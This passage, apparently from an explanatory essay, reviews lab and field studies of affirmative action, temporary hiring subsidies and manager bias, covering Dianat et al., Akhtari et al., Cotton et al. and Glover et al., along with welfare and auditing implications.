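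Dianat and colleagues describe the large subsidy as the mirror image of the first ten rounds because it made hiring profitable whatever the worker did. They find it telling that even this policy had no lasting effect. But the first stage discouraged workers directly, whereas the subsidy paid firms, and workers had to infer that training had become worthwhile. Purple workers still trained less than green ones during the large subsidy, so firms saw only limited evidence against the stereotype. Making training cheaper for purple workers would have been a closer mirror image and nearer to the direct rewards that Coate and Loury prefer.

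The change was also slow because participants' screens showed average behaviour since the first round. Suppose purple workers never trained in the first ten rounds and always trained in the next 20. At the end of a ten-round subsidy, the screen would still show a training rate of 67%, just enough for a firm to break even. Real employers may give more weight to recent applicants, in which case their beliefs would change faster.

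The 20-round subsidy left purple workers in a better position, but this is weak evidence that longer policies work. The hiring rate for purple workers ended nine percentage points above its level before the subsidy, an increase that was not statistically significant. The analysis included only three of the five sessions, and firms in those sessions were already more optimistic about purple workers before the subsidy. Purple hiring also rose by 31 percentage points in the first ten rounds, compared with 17 under the shorter subsidy of the same size. Dianat and colleagues think participants took the length of the policy into account from the start, but these groups may also just have cooperated better.

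Equal hiring rates can also hide a disadvantage that remains when places are limited. Dianat and colleagues used firms' stated beliefs to calculate how many would choose a purple worker over a green one if they could hire only one. For the small ten-round subsidy, the share was 5% before the subsidy, 48% during it and 7% afterwards. The large subsidy raised the share from 3% to 100%, but it fell back to 3% afterwards.

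Dianat and colleagues do not compare welfare, but one can estimate it from their payoffs. A worker and firm together earn 3,200 tokens if the worker trains and the firm hires, and 2,400 if neither happens. They earn 2,000 if the firm rejects a trained worker and 1,800 if it hires an untrained one. Given the training and hiring rates, pairs with a purple worker earned about 2,320 tokens on average after the small ten-round subsidy and 2,340 after the large one. Both averages are below the 2,400 they would have earned in the bad equilibrium, because many workers trained without being hired and many firms hired untrained workers. After the 20-round subsidy, they earned about 2,640. An analyst who assumes that the market reaches an equilibrium can therefore overstate welfare, even when assuming the worst equilibrium.

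This experiment cannot test the patronizing prediction, because training pays best for a worker who is certain to be hired, who gains 200 tokens by it. In Coate and Loury's game, such a worker has no reason to qualify. Which game is closer to a real job depends on whether qualified workers earn more than unqualified ones after being hired, for example through promotions.

The stakes were also small. Participants earned an average of $24.46 for about an hour, and training cost $2 in any round that counted. A real qualification may take years to earn, and people can't choose again in every round whether to get one. Workers in both laboratory games had no way to fake a qualification, so the results do not help predict gaming.

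### When a policy ends

The two experiments differ on whether a temporary policy can have a lasting effect. In Feltovich and colleagues' benign version, 51% of students invested during the quota and 48% afterwards, as the theory implies. But their computerized firm revised its beliefs after every round of the quota, which Dianat and colleagues' human firms largely failed to do. A regulator who wants to phase out a bonus, as in the earlier three-result example, therefore has to check that employers have noticed the rise in applicants' qualification rate, because the rise is not enough if employers still believe the old rate.

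Field evidence on this is mixed. Dianat and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Miller, in which temporary affirmative action had some positive effects that he attributes to employers improving their hiring practices. The basic hiring game leaves out such improvements. Feltovich and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Myers, whose results suggest that minority employment in California dropped sharply compared with the rest of the country after the state passed a ban on affirmative action in 1996. The effect of ending a policy may therefore depend on whether employers improved their hiring practices while it was in force.

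### Studying for college

College admissions provide a test with much higher stakes. In 2003, the US Supreme Court allowed universities to consider race in admissions, which reinstated affirmative action in three states. (The Court reversed its position in 2023.) Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (*Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, 2024) used the 2003 ruling to study students who had not yet applied. They found positive effects on SAT (college entrance test) scores nationwide, for both white students and underrepresented minorities. In Texas, racial gaps in school grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. Minority students' improvements were concentrated in the top half of the test score distribution, where the policy most increased the return to studying.

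Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, ran a randomized field experiment on the same question. They paid students according to how well they did on a mathematics exam compared with others, and tracked how much they studied on a mathematics website. When the competition favoured disadvantaged students, most of these students studied more and did better on the exam. Average effort and performance also rose, but the most able of the disadvantaged students did worse.

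Both studies are evidence against the idea that preferences generally make the favoured group stop trying. Their results fit better with the contest model of Emelianov and colleagues, in which members of the disadvantaged group still have to outdo one another. A contest can also explain why the most able students did worse. Suppose 40 students, half of them disadvantaged, compete for ten prizes. One disadvantaged student expects to come ninth and studies hard to stay in the top ten. If the organizer reserves five prizes for the disadvantaged group and she is the best in it, she can study less and still win one. Another disadvantaged student, who would come 25th overall but sixth in the group, is now one place away from a prize and has a new reason to study.

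Akhtari and colleagues found gains among students in the top half, while Cotton and colleagues found losses at the very top. Both results can hold if most of the top half in Texas were close to a selective university's admission standard and few were safely above it. A preference would then make effort more worthwhile for most of these students. Some of the very best may still have studied less, but an average over the top half would not show this.

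The gains for white students are also consistent with the hiring game, where a stricter standard can encourage people to qualify. A model in which affirmative action affects only the favoured group would leave out this benefit.

However, universities may change more than how they treat race. After California's ban, selective University of California campuses appear to have put less weight on SAT scores and more on school grades. If universities elsewhere also change what they reward, students may shift effort between measures without learning more overall. Higher SAT scores could partly reflect a shift of effort into test preparation, though better attendance is harder to explain that way.

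Grades, attendance and exam results do not measure total welfare, because they leave out the burden of the extra effort. The evidence also concerns admissions preferences, which are closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity or equalized odds. A university could meet either of the latter two criteria without favoring a group whose applicants it already judges accurately.

### Bias that changes performance at work

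In the hiring game, the employer's beliefs affect whether people qualify, but not how well a qualified person works. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) found in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that a manager's bias can also affect a worker's daily performance. They studied newly hired cashiers in 34 shops of a French grocery chain. A computer program set the cashiers' shifts without considering their preferences, so the manager they worked with on a given day was close to random.

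Glover and colleagues measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which compares how quickly people link North African and French names with words for competence and incompetence. They compared how each cashier performed under different managers. When the manager's bias was one standard deviation higher, cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names were absent about one percentage point more often; the average absence rate was 1.6%. On days they came in, they also spent about three fewer minutes at work, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Other cashiers showed no significant change in absence or working time.

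The true effects may be larger, because people's scores on this kind of test vary from one occasion to the next. Glover and colleagues estimate that this random error makes the effects look smaller by a factor of about 1.8. They also estimate that managers' bias reduced minority cashiers' pay by 2.5%, because the shops paid by time worked.

Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably spent less time with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. In a survey, minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers generally worked better under managers they remembered. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it probably works differently from the one Coate and Loury described. In their model, minority cashiers would make less effort because they expected a biased manager not to reward it. That was possible here, since managers advised on who should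 receive a longer contract, but minority cashiers did not report in the survey that biased managers disliked them or gave them less confidence.

A fairness criterion for hiring would not change how managers treat people afterwards. If minority workers perform worse under biased managers, the firm gains less from hiring them and may wrongly blame the workers. Parity would then cost the firm more than it would with unbiased managers, and the firm would see less evidence that its beliefs about minority workers were wrong.

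Managers' bias also makes it harder to judge hiring from personnel records. Under unbiased managers, minority cashiers in the French shops served 9% more customers than other cashiers. Glover and colleagues infer that the firm set a higher hiring standard for minorities to make up for their lower performance under biased managers, although they had no data on rejected applicants to confirm it. Across all managers, the estimated difference was only 2% and not statistically significant, so a regulator who saw only the average could conclude that the firm applied the same standard to everyone. An auditor who uses the share of each group's hires who turn out to be qualified would need to compare workers under similar managers, or the bias could hide a stricter standard.
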